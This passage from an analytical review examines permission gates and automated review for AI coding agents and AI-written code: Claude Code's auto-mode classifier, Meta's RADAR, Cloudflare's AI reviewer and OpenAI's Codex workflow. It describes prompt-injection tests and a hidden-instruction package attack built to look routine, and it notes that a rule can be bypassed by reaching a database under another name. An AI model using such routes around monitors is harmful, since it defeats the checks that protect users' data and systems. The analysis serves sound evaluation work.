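The 52 cases are also a biased sample, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may do worse on those. The sample also can't be used to compare people with the classifier, since some cases were included because people had caught them.

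The false-block rate of 0.4%, or about one wrong block in every 250 safe actions, is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic. Each wrong block usually does little harm, since Claude tries another way and the session continues. But Anthropic's employees may use Claude Code differently from its customers, and the classifier has no information about a customer's databases and servers until somebody describes them in the settings.

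At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't get in the way, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were correct, so the figure can't establish either claim.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since the March test. Apollo Research, a UK organisation that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't say whether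 the false-block rate changed.

A second outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off. If that average covers the same three models, about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded without auto mode, so the classifier had almost none to prevent.

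The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation. He describes a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second tool before running the tests. The second tool steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like a normal part of the job.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and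 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic's systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be harmful, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. A fair comparison needs the total number of sessions of each kind, which Anthropic doesn't give.

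Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advised them to keep reviewing by hand when working on important infrastructure. If they followed this advice, a larger share of manual sessions took place where serious harm was possible, and the manual rate would be higher even if both checks worked equally well. The grading is also open to doubt because Anthropic doesn't report whether people agreed with the model's scores.

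One bias may run the other way, against auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and a comparison by session puts auto mode at a disadvantage. The result fits the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

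### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more attractive if it can run for hours without stopping. The company also paid for the experiment and published the result itself. It disclosed the raw counts needed to calculate the overlap, but not the commands or how the vendor chose the testers.

The testers were paid to complete a session and had nothing to lose, so they may have read a delete command less carefully than an engineer whose own payment records are at risk. Some may even have reasoned that a destructive command does no damage in a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. To match the classifier, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for people answering dozens of prompts a day, though it's possible for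 someone who checks one important command.

How often danger appears could matter as much as the stakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. The results imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer. The tasks were easier to understand than shell commands, and participants had practised on examples first. Still, people did about as well as the automated reviewer when there were few prompts and many deserved refusal.

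Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. The swapped prompt also had nothing to do with the tester's task, so the classifier didn't face its usual difficulty of deciding what the user had meant to allow. A person has an advantage in deciding that, because the engineer at the shop knows whether "test refunds" included the ones in the shared database. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report an independent stress test that found much higher rates of both misses and false blocks, though they caution that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

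The experiment gives no false-block rate for people or the classifier. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The 0.4% figure makes it implausible that the classifier did this, but that figure comes from an earlier version running on other work. Nobody has published both the miss rate and the false-block rate for one version of the classifier on a set of commands that people also judged.

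Despite these objections, the experiment supports the conclusion that a user who clicks through a stream of prompts is a very poor check on obviously dangerous commands, and that the classifier is a much better one. It did not test careful experts or subtle commands, so the conclusion does not cover them.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97% in its August announcement. As with approval rates in code review, neither figure proves that users weren't paying attention. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was always to refuse. Late in a session, testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, not far above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The two groups differ, but the similar rates suggest that tired testers could hardly tell a dangerous command from a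 routine one.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents before it edits anything. A plan explains its purpose in ordinary language and appears once, when the user expects to make a decision. This supports asking people fewer, larger questions, as Chen does when he writes detailed plans and leaves the later checks to a gate.

But a high rejection rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. Users also reject a plan to ask for changes, so they may have rejected many of the 39% over taste or a missing detail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Rejecting a plan is closer to refusing an approach, and users may have more reason to object to an approach than to a single step. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have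 to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many users notice it.

A plan also leaves out details that the agent settles later. The engineer could carefully review and approve a sensible plan such as "Remove the old test refunds" without learning which database the agent will connect to, so something still has to check the command itself.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Users who follow this advice rely, for the most important commands, on the kind of check that missed 86% of dangerous commands in the experiment. The advice makes sense only if they have better conditions than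 the testers did, with few prompts, a system they know and time to read.

The shop could arrange this by leaving auto mode on and adding a rule that prompts the payment lead before any command that touches the payment database. She might then see three prompts a month instead of fifty a day. But the rule matches commands as the agent writes them, so a script that reaches the same database under another name would go to the classifier instead.

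## Companies that let automated checks approve or block changes

Meta (2022) said that a person had to review every change at the company, "without exception". Meta has since begun using RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that can approve and merge a change that nobody has read, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026).

Meta built it because the volume of code was growing. In one year, monthly changes per developer rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. Each change that a person merged also contained 105.9% more significant lines of code. If both figures are averages for the same developers, the amount of code to review per developer roughly tripled (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

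### A risk score built for code freezes

RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta developed for code freezes, which are periods, such as holidays, when a company stops most changes to avoid outages. Meta's early freezes blocked all changes, and engineers complained that this included edits to internal tools that couldn't hurt users. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the files that seemed most dangerous to change, and restricted changes only to those files.

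*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared these lists with statistical models by replaying past changes. The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused an incident. Holding back the same number of changes, a model that scored files would have caught 56%, and one that scored whole changes 60.8%. The best predictor was whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier incident.

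The second model also rated changes with more reviewers as riskier. Mockus and colleagues don't conclude that reviewers cause incidents. Engineers give extra scrutiny to changes they already distrust, and some of those changes fail anyway. The same selection problem affects any comparison of incident rates between changes that got different kinds of review, including Meta's later comparison of RADAR's changes with the rest.

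Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested whether a language model could do better. They trained it on Meta's past changes and on which of them had caused incidents, then ran it on 181,052 changes from the summer of 2023. Only 305 of these (0.17%) had caused an incident. The last column follows from those counts:

| Share of changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught by the statistical model | Caught by the language model | Changes the language model holds back for each one caught |
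|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | About 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | About 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | About 335 |

At the 10% level, the language model still misses more than half of the dangerous changes and delays about 140 changes for each one it catches. That may be tolerable over a holiday weekend, when a delayed change waits a few days, but the model would make a very poor permanent gate. "Caught" also means only that the model would have held the change back. Unless somebody finds the defect before the freeze ends, the change can still cause the same incident afterward.

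Engineers could also get around the freeze by giving a pre-approved reason. Over three days in July 2023, the file model held back 26% of changes, but engineers used these exceptions to merge about a third of those. If dangerous changes were as likely as others to get an exception, a model that flags 56% of dangerous changes would stop only about 37% of them. Meta had no incidents in those three days, which is encouraging, but three days is a very short test.

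During the following winter's freezes, Meta held back 16% of changes. It merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per merged change fell by about two thirds. The comparison has no control group, and improvements in testing or monitoring over the year could explain some of the fall. According to Meta (2025), during a 2024 partner event engineers later merged more than 10,000 changes that would once have had to wait, "with minimal production impact".

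Amazon's Prime Video has developed a similar model for live events, during which the company normally blocks all changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that on data from 2024 the model caught 78.8% of risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If only 0.17% of changes were risky, as in Meta's data, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,000 safe changes to reach 92.6%. The test data probably contained a much higher proportion of risky changes, in which case a larger share of the model's flags would be false alarms in a setting like Meta's. Prime Video's next step is to run the model during live events without letting it approve or block changes.

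### How RADAR handles a change

A code freeze uses the risk score to block dangerous changes, while RADAR uses it to let safe ones skip human review. If the score misses a bad change in RADAR, that change is merged without a person reading it.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from programs that make the same edit in many places, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. Meta reviews such a program once and can then approve all its changes without scoring or reading them. Other programs use a language model to write each edit, so RADAR checks each of their changes separately.

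A third source is RACER, an AI agent that works from "runbooks", prewritten prompts for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. RACER merges about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes need no human revisions. A runbook's changes are eligible for RADAR only if the runbook has gone 60 days without causing an incident and has few reverts, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge it by. Meta caps how many of a runbook's changes RADAR can merge in a day and permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that an agent can't alter the testing infrastructure unsupervised.

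For changes by people, RADAR requires the author to have a suitable role or a recent record of commits, and to belong to an on-call rotation so there is someone to call if the change breaks something. It also doesn't accept changes that a reviewer has already rejected, changes to open-source code, or changes to code covered by SOX, the US law on financial reporting. If the online shop's refund code fed its published accounts, the refund fix might need a human reviewer for that reason alone.

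An eligible change then gets a risk score, which RADAR compares with a percentile threshold. P5 means that only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk qualify, and P50 means that the safer half do. These are the usual settings, which each part of Meta can adjust:

| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Does the AI reviewer read it? | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | None | No | Review the program once |
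| RACER runbook on an approved list | P50 | Yes | Can reject the change before it merges |
| Other AI sources | P20 | Yes | Can reject the change before it merges |
| Human author | P5 | Yes | Review it after the merge, unless RADAR waives this |

AI-written changes face the looser thresholds. Adams and colleagues say that human and bot changes differ in risk and volume, and that the runbooks at P50 have good safety records. A runbook repeats one narrow task, so its past changes are a fair guide to the next one, and Meta can switch it off if it causes problems. An engineer's changes vary more, so past ones are a weaker guide. The thresholds therefore don't imply that AI generally writes safer code than people do. An engineer who asks an agent for a refund fix and submits it under their own name would presumably face the human threshold.

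With a P50 threshold, RADAR doesn't necessarily approve half of the changes it checks. If the percentile ranks a change against all changes at Meta, nearly every deletion of unused code could fall in the safer half. One part of Meta sets the threshold for bot changes so loosely that the risk score has almost no effect, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

That reviewer is a language model that classifies each edit in a change as safe or risky. Safe edits include formatting, deleting unused code, and adding tests or logging. Risky edits include bugs, security flaws and large structural changes, and a single one sends the whole change to a person. The model can approve a change only if it classifies every edit as safe and reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues give no error rate for changes that score 8, so that score can't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

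Treating added logging as safe is a little worrying, since uninstructed reviewers in the checklist experiment almost always missed a line that logged a password. But RADAR's reviewer also has instructions to look for exposed secrets, so it may do better.

The change must also pass automated validation, including the required tests. An approved bot change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge immediately and have a colleague review it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can always wait for a person's review instead.

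### Why RADAR's low incident rate proves little about reviewers

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, at up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

RADAR's results still don't show that it is better than a human reviewer, because it got the safest changes. In the 2023 results, the half of changes that the language model rated riskier contained 88.5% of those that caused incidents. The safer half therefore had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate, at a time when Meta's normal process was to have people review both. RADAR's changes also had to pass the rules on authors, code and runbooks, which should make them safer still. There would be a large gap between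 RADAR's changes and the rest even if its AI reviewer approved everything it read.

RADAR could be worse than human reviewers at judging the same changes. Suppose human reviewers would have let through one change that causes an incident for every 100,000 of these easy changes, and RADAR lets through two. RADAR's incident rate would still look excellent compared with the rate for a group that includes every difficult change in the company.

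The rates are also calculated per change that RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of those. Changes that never merge can't cause incidents, so including them lowers the rate. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, and the rates for other changes are per merged change, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate elsewhere, rather than a third. Its incident rate would still be very low, at about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere.

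According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Adams and colleagues probably mean that a reviewer would not have caught them, although the words literally mean only that no reviewer did. That would be useful evidence, particularly because bugs usually look more obvious to people who already know about them. But the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided, and they may not have judged incidents from human-reviewed changes in the same way. It also leaves out the reverts, some of which a reviewer might have prevented.

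Meta loosened RADAR's risk threshold from P25 to P50 during the rollout, and the approval rate then reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. Checking that conclusion would require the revert and incident rates before and after the change, but they report only one ratio for each, covering the whole rollout. They also don't report the approval rate before the change.

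The reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from posting a change to closing it, compared with human-reviewed changes, is also impossible, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Human-reviewed changes may have taken 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%. The other time figure, a 35% cut in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, makes sense as written. Both figures compare RADAR's easy changes with a harder mix.

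Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, the eligibility rules shifted during the rollout, and engineers can fix a problem without ever declaring an incident. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. They also say, based on a network analysis, that the loss of knowledge-sharing has been acceptable so far, but they don't present the results of that analysis.

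The rollout is evidence that Meta can pick out hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause incidents when software reviews them. This helps a company whose reviewers can't keep up, because they can spend their time on riskier changes. The rollout doesn't show how many defects people would have caught in the changes they no longer read.

Meta could compare RADAR with human review by randomly assigning eligible changes to one or the other. Incidents might be too rare to give a clear result. At a fiftieth of the 2023 rate, 250,000 changes would produce about nine incidents. Reverts are more common, and testing with planted defects would be faster.

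*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Meta covering 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. One group of changes got the usual review. For the other group, Meta's software assigned an extra human reviewer and showed a warning if the change's author tried to merge without dealing with the risk. The author could still merge after giving a reason.

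Changes in the second group got 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The number whose risk score ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. Since authors knew the score had triggered the warning, some may have edited their changes to lower the score without making the changes safer. The time reviewers spent actively reading rose by only 1%, surprisingly little given the extra reviewer. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents, so the trial shows that the warning and the extra reviewer changed behaviour, but not whether they prevented outages.

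### How Cloudflare's AI reviewer blocks a merge

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI mainly as an additional check on code changes. Like Anthropic's AI reviewer, its system reads changes before they merge and can block them. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that engineers often waited hours for a first human review, while the AI's median review takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds and costs about a dollar.

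Up to seven reviewers examine a change, each specializing in one area: security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, or whether the instructions for coding agents are up to date. Each labels its findings as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding is a problem that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. The reviewers also have instructions about what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

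A more capable model, the coordinator, then merges duplicate findings, discards weak ones and reads the code itself if it is unsure. Its verdict decides what happens:

| What the coordinator concludes | Result |
|---|---|
| No problems, or only suggestions | Approval |
| Some warnings, but no risk to live systems | Approval with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdrawal of any earlier AI approval |
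| Any critical finding, or a risk to live systems | Block |

Cloudflare deliberately set its AI review system to lean towards approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. This should reduce false blocks but let more problems through. The company doesn't regard the system as a replacement for human review. It warns that the AI struggles with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on timing.

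The number of specialists depends mostly on a change's size. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless a file's path suggests it concerns security. A short refund fix in a file called "refunds" might therefore never reach the security specialist. To save money, the system also removes lock files, which list the exact versions of outside packages, before any reviewer sees the change. An update that altered only a lock file would leave the reviewers nothing to read, so the company needs another check for those packages.

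### What 288 overrides can show

At Cloudflare, any human reviewer can override the automated review system and force an approval by commenting "break glass". In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, and engineers used the override on 288 of them (0.6%), the figure Cloudflare is proudest of.

The share of blocks that engineers overrode would be more useful than the 0.6% figure, which is a share of all merge requests. Most merge requests were probably never blocked, so there was nothing to override, and 0.6% is therefore not an upper limit on the false-block rate. If the system blocked 5,000 merge requests, the 288 overrides would be about 6% of the blocks. If it blocked 500, they would be 58%.

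Cloudflare doesn't report how many merge requests it blocked. Its specialists produced 7,425 critical findings, but one merge request can have several, and the system repeats unfixed findings when it reviews a change again. The code quality specialist produced 87% of the critical findings, so most findings serious enough to block a merge concern general defects in the code rather than security.

Engineers also use the "break glass" override for reasons other than a wrong verdict. It exists partly for urgent repairs and for times when the AI provider is down, and the system looks for the override comment before it starts its review. Some of the 288 overrides may have had no verdict to overrule, and others may have overruled a correct one because an outage was doing more harm than the defect would.

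The count could also omit many false blocks. If a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, the AI treats it as resolved. If the developer disagrees and explains why, the coordinator may drop the finding or reply with a counterargument. Other developers will make the requested edit because rewriting two lines is quicker than a dispute. None of these counts as an override. The developers' replies can also let a real defect through, so the number of exceptions in the ordinary sense is probably higher than 288.

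The low override rate shows that engineers seldom felt they had to force a merge. They would have done so far more often if the gate had regularly blocked good work and left them no other way past it, so the system is evidently tolerable to work with. But a gate that almost never blocked anything would also have few overrides, so the rate doesn't show how many defects get through.

Cloudflare could measure false blocks by asking engineers to judge whether each block was right in a random sample of merge requests they didn't write. Checking a sample of approved changes the same way would give some idea of the problems the automated checks missed.

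### When it makes sense to have few gates

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team of three engineers, later seven, who had the coding agent Codex write every line of an internal product. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests and had roughly a million lines of code. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. The team decided that most waiting was not worth it, so the repository has "minimal blocking merge gates". If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change.

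Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". A little algebra shows when that is true. Let *p* be the share of changes that are defective and *m* the gate's miss rate. Let *C* be the extra cost of dealing with a defect after the merge instead of before, including any harm it does, and let *W* be the average cost that the gate adds to each change through waiting and false blocks. The gate is worth having if:

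*p*(1 − *m*)*C* > *W*

Suppose 5% of changes are defective, and the gate misses half of them and adds ten minutes to each change. It then catches one defect in every 40 changes and adds 400 minutes in total. The team should drop the gate if a late fix takes only one more agent run and an hour of somebody's time, but keep it if a defect would mean paying 300 customers twice.

The OpenAI team's product fits the first case. It was new, and its users were several hundred OpenAI employees and some outside testers, who presumably expected faults. The argument holds elsewhere only if people notice defects soon after the merge and a revert undoes the damage. A revert can fix a bad screen layout, but it can't undo a leak of customer records or restore a file whose only copy was deleted.

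Someone must also have time to fix defects, and the defects must not spread before then. The OpenAI team had trouble with this because Codex copies patterns it finds in the code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. Agents now look for departures from written rules and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This takes much less time, but any assessment of merging quickly should include the Fridays spent cleaning up.

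The team also kept more automation than the word "minimal" implies. Custom checks enforce which parts of the program may depend on which others, how large a file can be and how the program records events. Codex can start the application, operate it in a browser and read its logs to confirm that a fix works. The team mostly stopped waiting for people to review changes, but it added fixed rules that Lopopolo says a human team might find pedantic.

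He concedes that so few gates "would be irresponsible in a low-throughput environment", but throughput isn't the only consideration. Waiting holds up more work when there are more changes, and fast agents make repairs quicker, but neither helps with harm that a revert can't undo. High throughput could also make a defect harder to find, since hundreds of later changes may depend on the bad one by the time someone notices it.

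Lopopolo reports no revert rate, incident count or number of defects that users found, so readers can't judge from his account how much effort the corrections took. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Lopopolo says he doesn't know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years, and he warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools.

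*Harness Engineering*, a response to his account on Martin Fowler's software website, suggests that such tooling should direct human input to where it matters most, but need not eliminate it. The online shop, for example, could let agents merge changes to a new internal dashboard but still require the payment lead to review changes to refunds.

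## Company records and surveys of human review as AI-written code grows

If human review prevents defects, code that gets more of it should have fewer defects later. Researchers looked for this pattern in project records long before coding agents. In 2014 McIntosh and colleagues studied how review coverage (the share of changes reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers take part) related to software quality in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Agarwal and colleagues cite such research as linking participation to later quality.

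The link between low review participation and defects is only a correlation. A team with time to discuss its changes probably also has time to test them, and a tight deadline can reduce both. The correlation can also run the other way, as in Meta's risk model, because teams assign extra reviewers to code they already distrust. Falling participation is a reasonable warning sign, but a company can't use it to predict how many more defects to expect if people stop reviewing.

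### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year by using AI. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

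To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using the tools, relative to co-workers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI's share of the increase is therefore uncertain, but reviewers had to handle the extra changes either way.

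The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

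Percentages alone hide the growth in volume. The table starts from 100 changes and assumes that the review percentages and the volume figure share a starting point:

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that people commented on rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

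Some of the silent approvals may have been careful, because the AI reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made. Still, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had more changes to approve and no more time to read them.

Changes that people reviewed moved slowly. After the target was announced, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and this figure then fell. Among changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, about 114 at the peak and still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by sending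 fewer changes through careful human review. Meta faced a similar backlog before it let RADAR approve changes.

### Whether flat revert rates show that quality held

At this company, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased. If reviewers had been catching many serious defects and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have become more common. He et al. interpret the figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable.

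The number of failures can grow even if reverts stay a steady share of all changes. For example, if 2% of a company's changes are reverts, it has 20 reverts in a month with 1,000 changes and 62 in a month with 3,100. Its customers may then notice three times as many failed changes. In the study, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all changes per developer grew 1.8 times.

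The study also counts changes that are themselves reverts, not changes that were later reverted. After the target was set, AI-written changes were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other changes. Engineers may simply write their reverts by hand, so this doesn't show that they undid AI-written code less often.

Teams also repair many defects without reverting anything. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, faster than new features (2.1 times) or changes overall. The extra fixes might have dealt with old bugs that nobody had time for before, or with new ones that AI introduced. He et al. couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They sorted changes largely by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which could explain some of the difference in growth.

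The researchers checked whether AI-written code needed more repair by tracking what the author of each change did next. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another change. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. The test covered at most two weeks after a merge, so it misses defects that took longer to appear, such as a refund error that shows up only in the quarterly accounts. It also misses any defect that a colleague fixed.

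The merge rate is even less informative. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or engineers may have abandoned more of their agents' attempts. The rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the reviewers had changed.

Several explanations fit the revert figures. The AI reviewer may have caught defects that people used to catch, the silent approvals may never have caught much, or the defects may not have surfaced yet. The first two would support using more automation, and the third would not. Telling them apart would require data on defects and incidents, sorted by the kind of review each change received.

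### More code, but not many more features

Chen and Stratton, the Harvard economists who measured the share of changes written by agents, have also studied what companies gain from AI coding tools. Jellyfish, which supplied their data, describes a preliminary version of the study covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Coding became faster and code quality didn't seem to suffer, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly.

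Jellyfish suggests, but has not shown, that code review may be one of the steps holding companies back, along with gathering requirements, design, testing and deployment. It also suggests that engineers might be spending the time they save on more thorough reviews, the opposite of what happened at the company He and colleagues studied. The account omits how Chen and Stratton measured quality, so the statement that it "didn't seem to suffer" calls for the same caution as a flat revert rate.

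Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that large gains in coding shrink before they reach users, and they attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula that economists use, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and carry equal weight, that elasticity gives:

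output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the calculation shows why a company could get far more code from its agents and ship only a little more software.

Replacing human review with a gate would relax this limit only if review is what delays the work. If the online shop's engineers are waiting for a decision on how refunds should work, automatic approval will only make them start waiting sooner. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. It isn't obvious that faster review would close that gap.

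### How bots inflate counts of review

Open-source projects publish their review records, so researchers can compare how people treat AI-written and human-written changes. Many of these comparisons count comments, and bots write a lot of them. At the company studied by He and colleagues, review bots wrote about half of all comments. Bots also answer within seconds, so counting a bot's first comment as the start of review makes it look as if changes hardly wait at all. He and colleagues therefore timed reviews from the first human response.

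*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five coding agents it examined drew more comments on average than human-written changes. It suggests that reviewers engage more actively with the agents' changes, but that conclusion holds only if people wrote the extra comments.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, separated the two. They compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same GitHub repositories and removed bots that had been mislabelled as people. They then sorted the comments people wrote into commands to AI agents (such as an instruction to fix a failed check), commands to other software, and everything else. The rates per change below follow from their counts:

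| | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes compared | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Share with a review by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Review comments per change | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people, per change | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| The same, without commands to agents or other software | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agent-written changes got 34% more comments in the raw count, but about 42% fewer when bot comments and commands are excluded. People reviewed nearly the same share of both kinds of change, so the difference is in how much they wrote and whom they were writing to.

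Even the last row includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so it overstates human scrutiny. But leaving out commands may discard some real review, since an engineer who tells an agent to fix a function has probably read it.

Duma and colleagues also report that 61% of the 33,596 agent-written changes in their full set got no review. In the repositories that also had human-written changes for comparison, only 29% of agent-written changes got none. Projects' habits differ so much that a comparison across different projects may reflect those habits more than whether an agent or a human wrote the change.

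Zhong and colleagues studied what happens after a review comment appears. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, chosen because AI already reviewed many of their changes. AI agents started 55.7% of the conversations, and between 85% and 87% of those ended after the first comment. Developers can fix a problem without replying, but code changes also followed less often than when a person reviewed another person's work. In 928 conversations, an agent was the first to comment on agent-written code, and in 94% of these it was commenting on its own code.

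When people discussed agent-written code, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments than they did over human-written code. They may have been paying closer attention, or the code may have been harder to get right. These conversations made up only 2.3% of the total, and they provide no evidence about what happened to agent-written changes that nobody discussed.

### Who counts as a reviewer

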